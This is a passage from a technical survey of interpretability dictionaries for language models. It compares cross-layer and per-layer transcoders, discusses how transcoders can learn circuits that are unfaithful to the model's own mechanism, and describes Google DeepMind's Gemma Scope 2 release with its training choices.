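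The main tests used GPT-2 small, with 100 million training tokens and 260 evaluation prompts. A CLT for this model needs 78 decoders and PLTs need only 12, so the team evened out the number of weights by giving the PLTs 131,072 latents per layer and the CLT 32,768. The PLTs ended up with about 7% more weights.

With at most a few hundred active latents per token, the CLTs generally had better replacement scores than the PLTs. Lindsey and colleagues describe the PLTs as worse, but not dramatically, and found the same ranking on Llama 3.2 1B. For an image model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that CLTs and PLTs had very similar effects on classification when they replaced the MLPs.

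Some of the August findings made training easier for small groups. JumpReLU worked best for CLTs but needed careful tuning, and TopK was a good alternative that needed less tuning. Training on unshuffled activations was less stable but barely changed the final result.

The team also looked for substitutes for a CLT that need less compute. Skip connections seemed promising because a latent's output also passes through the skip matrices of later layers, which in effect gives the latent a decoder for each of those layers. On GPT-2 small, skip connections lowered the PLTs' reconstruction error but generally worsened their replacement scores, except when very few latents were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped, but less than switching to a CLT. Google DeepMind later had more favorable results with them in Gemma Scope 2.

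Another substitute, the incremental CLT, gives each latent one encoder and one decoder per layer and adds up its activations from layer to layer. This takes about as much computation as PLTs with the same total number of latents. Incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs with a similar number of weights, and adding skip connections brought them close to ordinary CLTs. The team could not yet explain this.

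### Why lower error can leave a graph no better

Within an architecture, lower reconstruction error usually meant a higher replacement score. The relationship was weaker across architectures, because the replacement score depends on both how accurately a layer's whole output is reconstructed and where each part of that output comes from.

Suppose an MLP should output 10 in some direction. In a plain transcoder, the latents supply 8 and the error node supplies the other 2. In a skip transcoder, the latents supply 4, the linear path supplies 5.5, and the error node supplies only 0.5, so reconstruction is much better. But the linear path copies everything in the residual stream, including what earlier error nodes added. If 40% of the linear path's 5.5 came from those nodes, another 2.2 of the output is unexplained. Assuming the latents trace back fully to the prompt, the unexplained share rises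 from 20% to 27%.

The entire linear path can reduce the reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier latents can raise the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues think something like this explains their skip results.

They saw a similar split when they fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2. They inserted all the transcoders at once, without error nodes, and trained them to match both the original model's next-token distribution and each layer's output.

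| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Average FVU | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement model's predictions improved, but the graphs got slightly worse. One likely reason is that the transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors, which helps the final prediction without making any single layer more accurate. This doesn't improve an attribution graph, because its error nodes already make the output exact. The team suggested that weighting reconstruction more heavily might have helped, but didn't pursue it.

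The number of active latents also affects the replacement score. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B with several sparsity methods and scored graphs for 100 prompts. A JumpReLU CLT had a replacement score of 0.589, slightly above the 0.577 of a CLT that used TopK in each layer, even though its FVU was worse (32% against 28%). They attribute the higher score to its larger number of active latents (452 per token against 360), which gave influence more paths that avoid the error nodes.

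Lindsey and colleagues tested how sparse a dictionary should be if its graphs will be pruned anyway. They trained CLTs at several sparsity levels and pruned each one's graphs by different amounts. The best graphs of a given size came from combining moderate training sparsity with moderate pruning. They recommend training with an L0 about 5 to 10 times the number of latents per token wanted in the final graph, or about 50 to 100 for a graph with 10 latents per token. Pruning has the advantage of taking the prompt into account, while the training penalty has to work for all text.

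### The greater-than task again

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a CLT on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to predict an end year later than the start year. Dunefsky and colleagues had used the same task for their first transcoders.

Goodfire's CLT had 49,152 latents per layer, an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%, in line with Anthropic's results on 18L. The researchers made an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the latents with the most influence on the ten likeliest answers. They then changed the starting year and recorded which answers each latent raised or lowered. Some of the latents were:

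| Starting years that activate the latent | Answers it raises |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Mostly those above 60 |
| 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Numbers near 11 |
| Odd years | Even numbers |
| Below 27 | Low numbers |

Goodfire found relevant latents without the laborious experiments that the earlier neuron analysis had needed, but the resulting account was messier. The latent in the first row can make 62 a more likely answer even when the war started in 1790, which is wrong. The latent in the last row favors small numbers, which is also wrong for this task. The even-number latent fires in ordinary text before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as on "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

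The latent specific to 11 looks more like an entry in a lookup table than part of a method for comparing numbers. This is partly due to the experiment's design, because a search that starts from a single prompt about 1711 will favor latents specific to 11. Goodfire notes that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The table also shows each latent's effect in isolation, which for several latents didn't match the texts that activated them most.

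### Lookup tables in place of geometry

Narrow number latents are a problem if the model itself uses a general rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found evidence of such a rule in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers along a generalized helix, a curve that moves forward as the number grows while also going round in circles. A circle that repeats every ten numbers represents $n$ as

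$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right),$$

so each step of 1 is a turn of 36°. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, much as a clock hand moves on by a number of hours. For 36 + 59, the angles of the last digits are $6\times36°=216°$ and $9\times36°=324°$. They add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the angle for 5. The last digit of 95 is indeed 5.

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs of the same task don't recover this structure. The graphs contain latents for particular combinations of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, but nothing in a graph shows that one rotation covers all hundred ordered pairs of last digits. The training loss rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so the transcoder "shatters" the curve into separate pieces.

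The same thing happens outside arithmetic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curved surface, or manifold, and families of sparse latents divide that surface into discrete ranges. The researchers compared these latents to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

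The geometry may be recoverable from the latents as a group. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data made by mixing a few known manifolds. Groups of latents reproduced the manifolds' shapes well, and the researchers could find these groups without labels. The SAEs worked best with about four active latents, the number used to generate the data. With fewer, they split each manifold among unrelated groups. Nobody knows the right number for a real model in advance.

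*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) distinguishes two worries about transcoders. A transcoder may use many discrete latents to approximate a curve accurately. Its account is then true but needlessly complicated, which makes the model harder to understand. The more serious worry is that the transcoder gets the right output by a different mechanism from the model's, because its account is then wrong.

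### The right output by the wrong mechanism

Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, showed in August 2025 how the second problem can arise even in a single layer. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each number has its own pair of neurons, and no number affects another's output. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned nearly the same pairs. Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that fired on $p$ and output all of $p$ at once, and the ordinary latents for the first three numbers stopped firing on it. The original layer processes $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorized something the layer had not.

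The sparsity penalty explains this, because handling $p$ the ordinary way takes three active latents and the special latent does it with one. When $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the special latent saves an average of 0.1 active latents per input with no loss of accuracy. The incentive is the same as in feature absorption. In Olah's experiments, memorization depended on the product of how often $p$ appeared and how strong the penalty was, and it did not occur when either was absent.

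The mismatch becomes visible when the input changes slightly. Suppose the special latent computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which is 1 on $p$. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the true output for the first three numbers is $(0.9,\,1,\,1)$. The special latent also falls to 0.9, and as long as the ordinary latents stay silent, the transcoder outputs $(0.9,\,0.9,\,0.9)$. For these three numbers, the slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs (the Jacobian) are

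$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An attribution graph would therefore report that all three inputs caused each output, when in the layer only one did.

Olah tried adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing it in full would take a lot of computation, but comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions gives the same result on average. The special latent disappeared, although the three ordinary latents were still slightly inaccurate. Olah presents the work as preliminary. It may not carry over directly to real models, where superposition probably adds many small slopes to a layer's Jacobian that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

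A per-layer transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which limits how far it can depart from the model's computation. A CLT has more freedom because a single latent can stand for many steps between the layer it reads and the later layers it writes to. When Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic first proposed the design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), they warned that its causal description would probably differ from the model's own.

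### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a tiny model whose circuit they had set by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

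$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a is true and b is false, $e=1-(-1)-1=1$. If they are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. So $e+f$ is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and $g+h$ does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only when both are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate matters.

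The team trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The second-layer PLT learned the real step, reading only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. The CLT used eight first-layer latents and no second-layer latents. Four of the eight each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. They wrote the intermediate values to the first layer's output and the final answer to the second layer's output.

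A latent of this kind could compute $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, which is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four such latents are enough to compute $i$ correctly for every input. But setting $e$ to zero between the two layers changes $i$ in the original model from $1+1-1=1$ to $0+1-1=0$. The CLT still predicts 1, because its latent reads only the inputs, not $e$. A graph made with the CLT would show the inputs causing the answer directly and omit the step that the answer depends on.

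The CLT loss encourages this because adding decoders to an active latent costs little. The sparsity penalty depends on the length of all a latent's decoder directions joined end to end. If a latent writes with length $r$ to each of $N$ layers, that length is

$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2+\dots+r^2}=\sqrt{N}\,r,$$

while $N$ separate latents of length $r$ would have a total length of $Nr$. For nine layers, that is $3r$ against $9r$. For strong latents, the tanh in Anthropic's penalty makes sharing cheaper still. In a TopK CLT the extra decoders are free, because TopK counts a latent once regardless of how much it writes.

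A shallow network usually needs more units than a deep one to compute the same thing, so the shortcut might require too many latents for complicated functions. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that 16 inputs are far easier to memorize than real text. They expect partial collapse in language models, with only some intermediate steps missing.

### Signs of the same effect in language models

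Nobody knows the true circuit in a language model, so the evidence there is indirect. If a CLT's early latents replace computation in later layers, the CLT should have more active latents in early layers than in later ones. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. The first layer's L0 was often more than three times that of later layers in the CLT, but L0 was similar across layers in the PLTs. They trained all the PLTs together on one combined loss, as they did the CLT, so the difference probably comes from the cross-layer decoders.

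They compared attribution graphs on Gemma 2 2B from Hanna and Piotrowski's CLT with graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders. Each layer contributed a similar share to the predicted token with the transcoders, whereas nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers with the CLT. This comparison is less controlled, because different groups trained the two dictionaries with different activation functions.

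Even a perfectly faithful CLT would show some shift towards early layers, because when it correctly merges a chain of duplicate latents, it keeps only the one at the start. An uneven L0 across layers is therefore not enough to tell whether the CLT merged duplicates or skipped a step.

Zhuo and colleagues found a milder shift toward the first layers in a CLT for Qwen3-8B, where most of the selected latents were still in later layers. Their method selects the 360 strongest latents per token across all 36 layers, so the number can vary by layer. Layer 3 averaged 13.8 latents, even though the first few layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer averaged 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain the early surplus in the same way as Lange and colleagues. But layer 16, one of the hardest to reconstruct, had the highest average, at 14.4.

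### Two readings of the MIT License

The MIT License, a software license that appears very often in training data, allows people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of a program. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with a probability close to 1. Lange and colleagues asked whether this prediction comes only from memorized text or also from general grammar, and got opposite answers from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

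The PLT graph contained two groups of late latents. One made every form of "sell" more likely, including "sold" and "selling". The other fired on lists of present-tense verbs and made more present-tense verbs likely to follow. Both groups therefore made "sell" more likely. Some paths ran directly from words specific to the license, which may be memorization, but most of the circuit looked like general language processing with a small correction for this text.

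In the CLT graph, a latent for "sell" and another for the commas in this list connected mainly to latents in the first two layers. Each of those latents fired either on a single token or on almost everything. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that Gemma had memorized the sentence and used no general grammar to complete it.

The team then checked whether the present-tense latents were real. The latents fired on 11 of 20 new lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". On a license the team had made up, suppression similarly changed the predictions to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The team found no matching latents in the CLT.

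These tests are good evidence that Gemma represents verb form in a way that influences its answer, and that the CLT graph left this out. They don't establish how much of the prediction comes from memory. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this prompt, and that some of the intermediate structure in the PLT graph could be an artifact of the PLTs. The prompt is also only one example, chosen because the two graphs disagreed.

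### Objections and proposed repairs

Readers of an earlier online version questioned how much the toy model proves. One wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the original model give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. For instance, with $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original model computes $e=2$ and therefore $i=1$. Four latents like the one described above would all be inactive and give 0. This reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

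One of the authors agreed that a faithful replacement should usually behave like the original on new data, but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than matching behavior. For example, two programs can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs always match, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. This difference matters when a researcher wants to know the effect of changing an intermediate step, as in the example of setting $e$ to zero.

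Another reader pointed out that a single MLP layer can compute the toy function, and asked whether the missing step mattered. The reader also thought the license example might show only that this particular CLT lacked one latent. The author replied that a CLT is meant to show how the model solved the task, and this model used two steps. The paper claims that the loss encourages gaps like the missing latent, so they should recur. A single case can't establish that, and the author said the team was working on more.

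The paper recommends checking an apparent duplicate by blocking the connection between the layers involved. If several layers are each adding part of the same concept, the later layers should still add their parts without the earlier layers' output. The behavior should fail if a later layer depends on that output, as in the toy model.

Lange and colleagues also proposed changes to the training, which they had not tested:

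- Add up the lengths of a latent's decoder directions separately, so that writing to $N$ layers costs about $N$ times as much as writing to one. They considered this the most promising option.
- Let each latent write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. An 80-layer model would then need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, but the CLT could no longer merge concepts that persist for longer.
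- Penalize large differences in L0 between layers. This could force a CLT to invent latents for layers that do little.
- Reward latents for matching the activity of the model's own neurons as well as its outputs.

Anthropic had tried versions of the first two on crosscoders, related dictionaries that reconstruct the residual stream at many layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues used the summed lengths in all their 2024 experiments. They noted that the joined length gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active latents, but is less suitable for finding what is specific to one layer. Limiting each latent to a window of layers worsened the loss roughly in proportion to how narrow the window was, so no short window gave most of the benefit of spanning all layers.

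Jakob Hansen tested the summed lengths on CLTs for Qwen3 models and reported the results in a reply to the post. The spread of L0 across layers hardly changed. The decoder lengths varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. Hansen suggested penalizing the decoder lengths directly as well. The test doesn't rule out the repair, because Hansen gave no figures and the spread of L0 is only a rough sign of skipped steps.

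The tanh itself may be part of the reason. Take a latent that writes to nine layers, and let $s$ be its penalty input (activation times decoder length times the constant) for each layer alone:

| | Weak latent ($s=0.1$) | Strong latent ($s=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined length | $\tanh(0.3)\approx0.29$ | $\tanh(9)\approx1$ |
| Summed lengths | $\tanh(0.9)\approx0.72$ | $\tanh(27)\approx1$ |

Summing greatly increases the penalty for sharing when the latent is weak, but makes no difference when it is strong. Applying the tanh to each layer separately and then adding the results would raise the strong latent's penalty to almost 9. Hansen also linked to bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders*, a public set of CLTs that covers the base models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and works with circuit-tracer.

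## Gemma Scope 2: one suite with all the new objectives (December 2025)

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which combined Matryoshka SAEs, skip transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in one public suite. It covers Gemma 3, a family of open models released earlier that year in pretrained ("base") and instruction-tuned ("chat") versions. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team wrote that it had given lower priority to basic research on SAEs but hoped the dictionaries would still be useful to others. The suite is much larger than the first Gemma Scope, but Google published few tests of whether the new objectives had fixed the problems that motivated them.

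### What Google released

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters). Every size has the same set, except that only the two smallest have cross-layer transcoders.

| Dictionary | Layers | Latents | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream | Every layer | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
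| SAEs on the same three sites | Four layers | 16K, 64K, 256K (and 1M for the residual stream) | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | Every layer | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | Four layers | 16K, 64K, 256K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Weakly causal crosscoders on the residual stream | Four layers together | 64K, 256K, 512K, 1M | 50, 150 |
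| CLTs, with and without skip connections (270M and 1B only) | All layers together | 256K, 512K | 50, 150 |

The four layers lie about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model). Each dictionary has one version for the base model and another for the chat model. The first Gemma Scope had few SAEs trained on chat models and had transcoders for only one model.

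For the four-layer sets, the crosscoders and the CLTs, the team also trained copies from different random starting points, using one combination of width and L0 for each. Researchers can compare these copies to check whether a latent reappears across training runs.

Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025) reports over 1 trillion trained parameters in total and about 110 petabytes of stored data. The first suite used roughly a fifth as much storage.

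The file names label sparsity as "small", "medium" or "big", which the team's announcement defines as an L0 of 10 to 20, 30 to 60 and 90 to 150. The model card for the 4B chat model, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, instead gives 60 to 150 for the top level. Each dictionary's configuration file has the exact L0. For finding latents tied to a behavior, the team recommends the residual-stream SAEs in the four-layer sets, with a medium L0 and about 262,000 latents (listed as 256K in the table). For attribution graphs, it recommends the transcoders that cover every layer, with skip connections, and the 16K width when compute is limited.

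Those every-layer transcoders come only in the small and big sparsity levels. As a rule of thumb, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 times as many active latents as the final graph needs. By that rule, the big transcoders suit a graph with 10 to 20 latents per token, while the small ones leave little to prune.

### Setting the sparsity in advance

Most SAE training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, and researchers have to find the $\lambda$ that produces the L0 they want. McDougall and colleagues instead set a target, $L_0^{\star}$, and penalized the squared distance from it:

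$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\star}}\big(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0-L_0^{\star}\big)^2,$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. With a target of 50, having 60 active latents costs $4\lambda$, compared with $60\lambda$ under the ordinary penalty. Having 40 also costs $4\lambda$, so training pushes the count up when it is too low as well as down when it is too high. At 100 active latents, twice the target, both penalties equal $100\lambda$. McDougall and colleagues describe the *slopes* as roughly equal at that point, but by their formula the quadratic penalty is four times as steep there.

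The penalty still doesn't depend on which latents fire. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, and 50 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens together add the same amount. Latents that fire on a large share of text often have no discernible meaning, so the team added a second penalty on them. A latent's firing frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the method for estimating slopes in JumpReLU training also works for this penalty. Google's earlier version of the idea replaced the sparsity penalty entirely.

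In a test on 50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, a strong setting of the second penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Under that limit, the dictionary would have to divide a concept that applies to a third of all tokens among at least four latents, or leave it out of the reconstruction. That would work against Matryoshka training, which is supposed to give broad concepts their own latents. McDougall and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

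Gemma Scope 2 also uses a version of the Matryoshka loss, but the paper doesn't give the prefix sizes or their weights. Chanin and colleagues found in their work on hedging that both affect how much the early latents mix in related concepts.

Before training, the team scaled the activations at each site to a mean squared length of 1, since activations can differ in size by orders of magnitude across layers and sites. This let the team use the same learning rate and other settings everywhere. Afterwards the team built the scaling into the released weights, so users don't have to apply it.

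### Fine-tuning on predictions and on chat

A dictionary trained only on reconstruction can spend its capacity on parts of an activation that the model barely uses. For a few dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues therefore added a short end-to-end fine-tuning stage, in which the loss also depends on the model's next-token predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}}=\frac{\text{MSE}+\alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}+10^{-8}}.$$

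MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the KL term to the size of the reconstruction error, so $\beta$ alone sets their relative weight. For example, if the reconstruction error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.05, $\alpha$ is 4 and both terms equal 0.2 when $\beta=1$. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients. Without the rescaling, the same $\beta$ would weight the two terms differently for every layer, width and sparsity level.

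Better predictions don't guarantee better attribution graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 skip transcoders in a similar way, the KL divergence fell but the replacement score got slightly worse.

To train dictionaries for the Gemma 3 chat models, the team took user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant's oasst1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each model generate its own responses. It then fine-tuned the base model's dictionaries on activations from these conversations. Starting from the base dictionaries made training faster and more stable. Each latent in the chat dictionary also began as the same-numbered latent in the base dictionary, so researchers can compare the two to see how chat training changed what that latent responds to. But the number of latents stays the same, so representing a concept that exists only in the chat model means repurposing an existing latent.

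### Weakly causal crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary that reconstructs activations from several places at once, so one latent can represent a concept that persists through many layers. In an unrestricted crosscoder, a latent reads all those layers together, so it could use information from layer 53 to reconstruct layer 16, even though the model never passes information from later layers to earlier ones.

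In a *weakly causal* crosscoder, each latent reads one layer and can write only to that layer and later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and both $\ell$ and $\ell'$ run over the four chosen layers, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}^{\ell}=b^{\ell}+\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,f^{\ell'}(x^{\ell'}).$$

In the 27B model, a latent that reads layer 16 has decoder directions for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, while one that reads layer 40 has them only for 40 and 53. The four layers therefore need ten decoder matrices. "Weakly" means that a latent may help reconstruct the layer it reads.

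A crosscoder has the same structure as a CLT, but it reconstructs the whole residual stream, including what attention has added, rather than predicting only what each MLP adds. Suppose a concept appears by layer 16 and the model gradually rotates it into a different direction by layer 40. Separate SAEs would have unrelated-looking latents at the two layers, whereas a crosscoder can use one latent with two decoder directions. This makes crosscoders useful for following a concept through the model, but less useful for finding out how the model computes something, particularly since the 27B crosscoder skips the 14 layers between the first two it covers.

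### Building multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones

A CLT for the 18-layer 270M model has 171 decoder matrices, but one for the 62-layer 27B model would need 1,953, each with much longer columns. To save computation, McDougall and colleagues fetched only the decoder columns of active latents instead of multiplying by whole matrices. The arithmetic then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers, so the team had to split the decoders across many chips.

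In its announcement, the team describes every dictionary as JumpReLU, trained with the quadratic penalty. But according to an appendix to the paper, the team typically trained transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK, which suits the column-fetching method, and then converted them to JumpReLU.

To shorten training further, the team built the starting point for each multi-layer dictionary out of finished single-layer ones. Simply joining them produced many duplicates, because dictionaries for different layers contained latents for more or less the same concept. The procedure the team settled on is:

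1. Take the first latents from the earliest layer's dictionary. Matryoshka training has already put the more important ones near the front.
2. Compare each chosen latent's decoder direction with the encoder directions in every later layer, and cross out the latents with the largest dot product.
3. Move to the next layer and take the first latents that remain, then repeat.
4. Start training with a high L0 target, based on how often all the chosen latents fire, and lower it to the final value over 50,000 steps.

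For example, suppose a chosen latent writes $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and a later layer has three latents with encoder directions $(0.6,\,0.8)$, $(1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,-1)$. The dot products are 1, 0.6 and −0.8, so the procedure excludes the first latent and leaves the other two available.

In residual-stream SAEs, a large dot product usually indicates a duplicate, because a latent tends to read and write similar directions. In transcoders, it can instead indicate that an early latent strongly excites a later one. The dot product between the early latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction is the fixed factor in Dunefsky and colleagues' circuit method, which measures this effect. For example, a latent for Texas might have a large dot product with a later latent for Austin because the model uses Texas to find Austin. Removing the Austin latent as a duplicate would remove a real step,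 the same kind of error that Lange and colleagues found in CLTs. Training could restore the missing latent, but McDougall and colleagues don't report a test of this.

In Gemma Scope 2's multi-layer dictionaries, the number of active latents generally rose through the network and dropped near the end. This is mildly reassuring because it is closer to the pattern in Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B than to that in the GPT-2 CLT, where active latents were concentrated in the first layer.

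McDougall and colleagues also tracked how far a crosscoder's decoder directions moved from their starting values during training. The average cosine similarity to those values fell but stayed fairly high, which they take to mean that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a crosscoder needs to learn. It could also mean that training settles near wherever it starts. A crosscoder trained from random weights would help tell these explanations apart, but the paper doesn't include one.

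### Fidelity, frequency and interpretability

The fidelity results resemble those for the first Gemma Scope. On 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, SAEs on the residual stream again increased the model's loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, though their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was roughly comparable. Wider dictionaries and higher L0 values gave better reconstructions. For the 1B model, neither width nor L0 had much effect on interpretability scores.

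Those scores measure how well a judge model can pick out the passages on which a latent fires. In residual-stream SAEs at four layers of the 1B base model, latents that fired more often scored slightly worse. This somewhat supports the frequency penalty, although the test probably favors rare latents anyway. A latent that fires only on one unusual word is easy to describe, and the passages it fires on are easy to tell apart from unrelated ones.

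### The disagreement over skip connections

The team calls skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit analysis. Skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0 for both transcoders and CLTs. This agrees with *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), in which skip transcoders increased the model's loss less than plain transcoders or SAEs did at all three widths tested, from 32,768 to 131,072 latents.

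It is less clear whether skip connections improve attribution graphs. McDougall and colleagues ranked the latents in a graph by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer latents than per-layer transcoders, and skip connections reduced the number for both. But they show this comparison for only one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on the 1B chat model.

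Using 260 prompts, Lindsey and colleagues had found that skip connections helped on Llama 3.2 1B but generally worsened replacement scores on GPT-2 small, except in very sparse dictionaries.

The two groups measured different things, so both results could be right. For example, suppose error nodes have 40% of the influence in each of two graphs, and three latents have 30%, 20% and 10% in the first but 20% each in the second. The first graph is more concentrated, which is the property McDougall and colleagues looked for, but error nodes lower the replacement score equally in both. Llama and Gemma 3 also have gated MLPs, unlike GPT-2, so skip connections may work better in newer designs. And some Gemma Scope 2 transcoders have a target L0 of only 10, which may put them in the very sparse range where Lindsey and colleagues also saw a benefit.

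A software error complicates the comparison. In the release notes for circuit-tracer 0.3.1, dated 14 January 2026, Hanna and colleagues report that the library had left out the skip connection when it calculated error nodes for skip transcoders. If an MLP should output 10 in some direction, and the latents supply 4 and the skip connection 5.5, the error node should be 0.5. Without the skip connection, it becomes 6. The mistake also enlarged every edge leaving the error node. According to the notes, it affected graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. The notes also describe a second fix, for error nodes at the first four token positions in Gemma 3 chat models.

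Anyone who used an earlier version to compare skip and plain transcoders would have overestimated the error in the skip graphs and probably underestimated their replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues' GPT-2 result also favored plain transcoders, and some of circuit-tracer's developers worked on that study. But the study doesn't specify which library computed its scores, and EleutherAI, which also took part, had its own. If the bug affected the study, skip transcoders' benefit on Llama was larger than reported, and their disadvantage on GPT-2 may have been smaller or absent. Repeating the GPT-2 test with the corrected code would settle this.

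The error can't explain the favorable results. FVU and language-model loss don't involve error nodes, and if McDougall and colleagues used an affected version for their influence curves, the error would more likely have hurt skip connections than helped them. It is less of a concern for Gemma 3 graphs on Neuronpedia's website, because Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that version 0.3.1 made Gemma 3 circuit tracing possible there. By then, people could browse more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 latents on the site.

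An outside test gives some evidence that the suite's transcoders produce useful graphs, although it doesn't isolate the effect of skip connections. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured replacement scores on 30 prompts, with the model's own most active neurons as the baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons in the practical range of 10 to 100 active units per token, while TopK transcoders did not. They also found that many of the suite's late-layer latents closely copy single neurons.

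### Did Matryoshka training fix the earlier flaws?

Google DeepMind told the public that Matryoshka training "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". In its more technical announcement, the team said only that others had documented a reduction in feature absorption. The paper contains no absorption score for any of the new dictionaries. It lists feature splitting, and whether Matryoshka SAEs help with it, among the open problems that researchers could use the suite to study.

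The closest thing to a direct test of the Matryoshka loss is an appendix on how often latents fire. In residual-stream SAEs for the 1B base model, the loss put latents that fired considerably more often near the front of the Matryoshka order, although the order didn't follow frequency exactly. This is little evidence about absorption, because a latent for words beginning with S could sit near the front, fire often and still fail to fire on "short".

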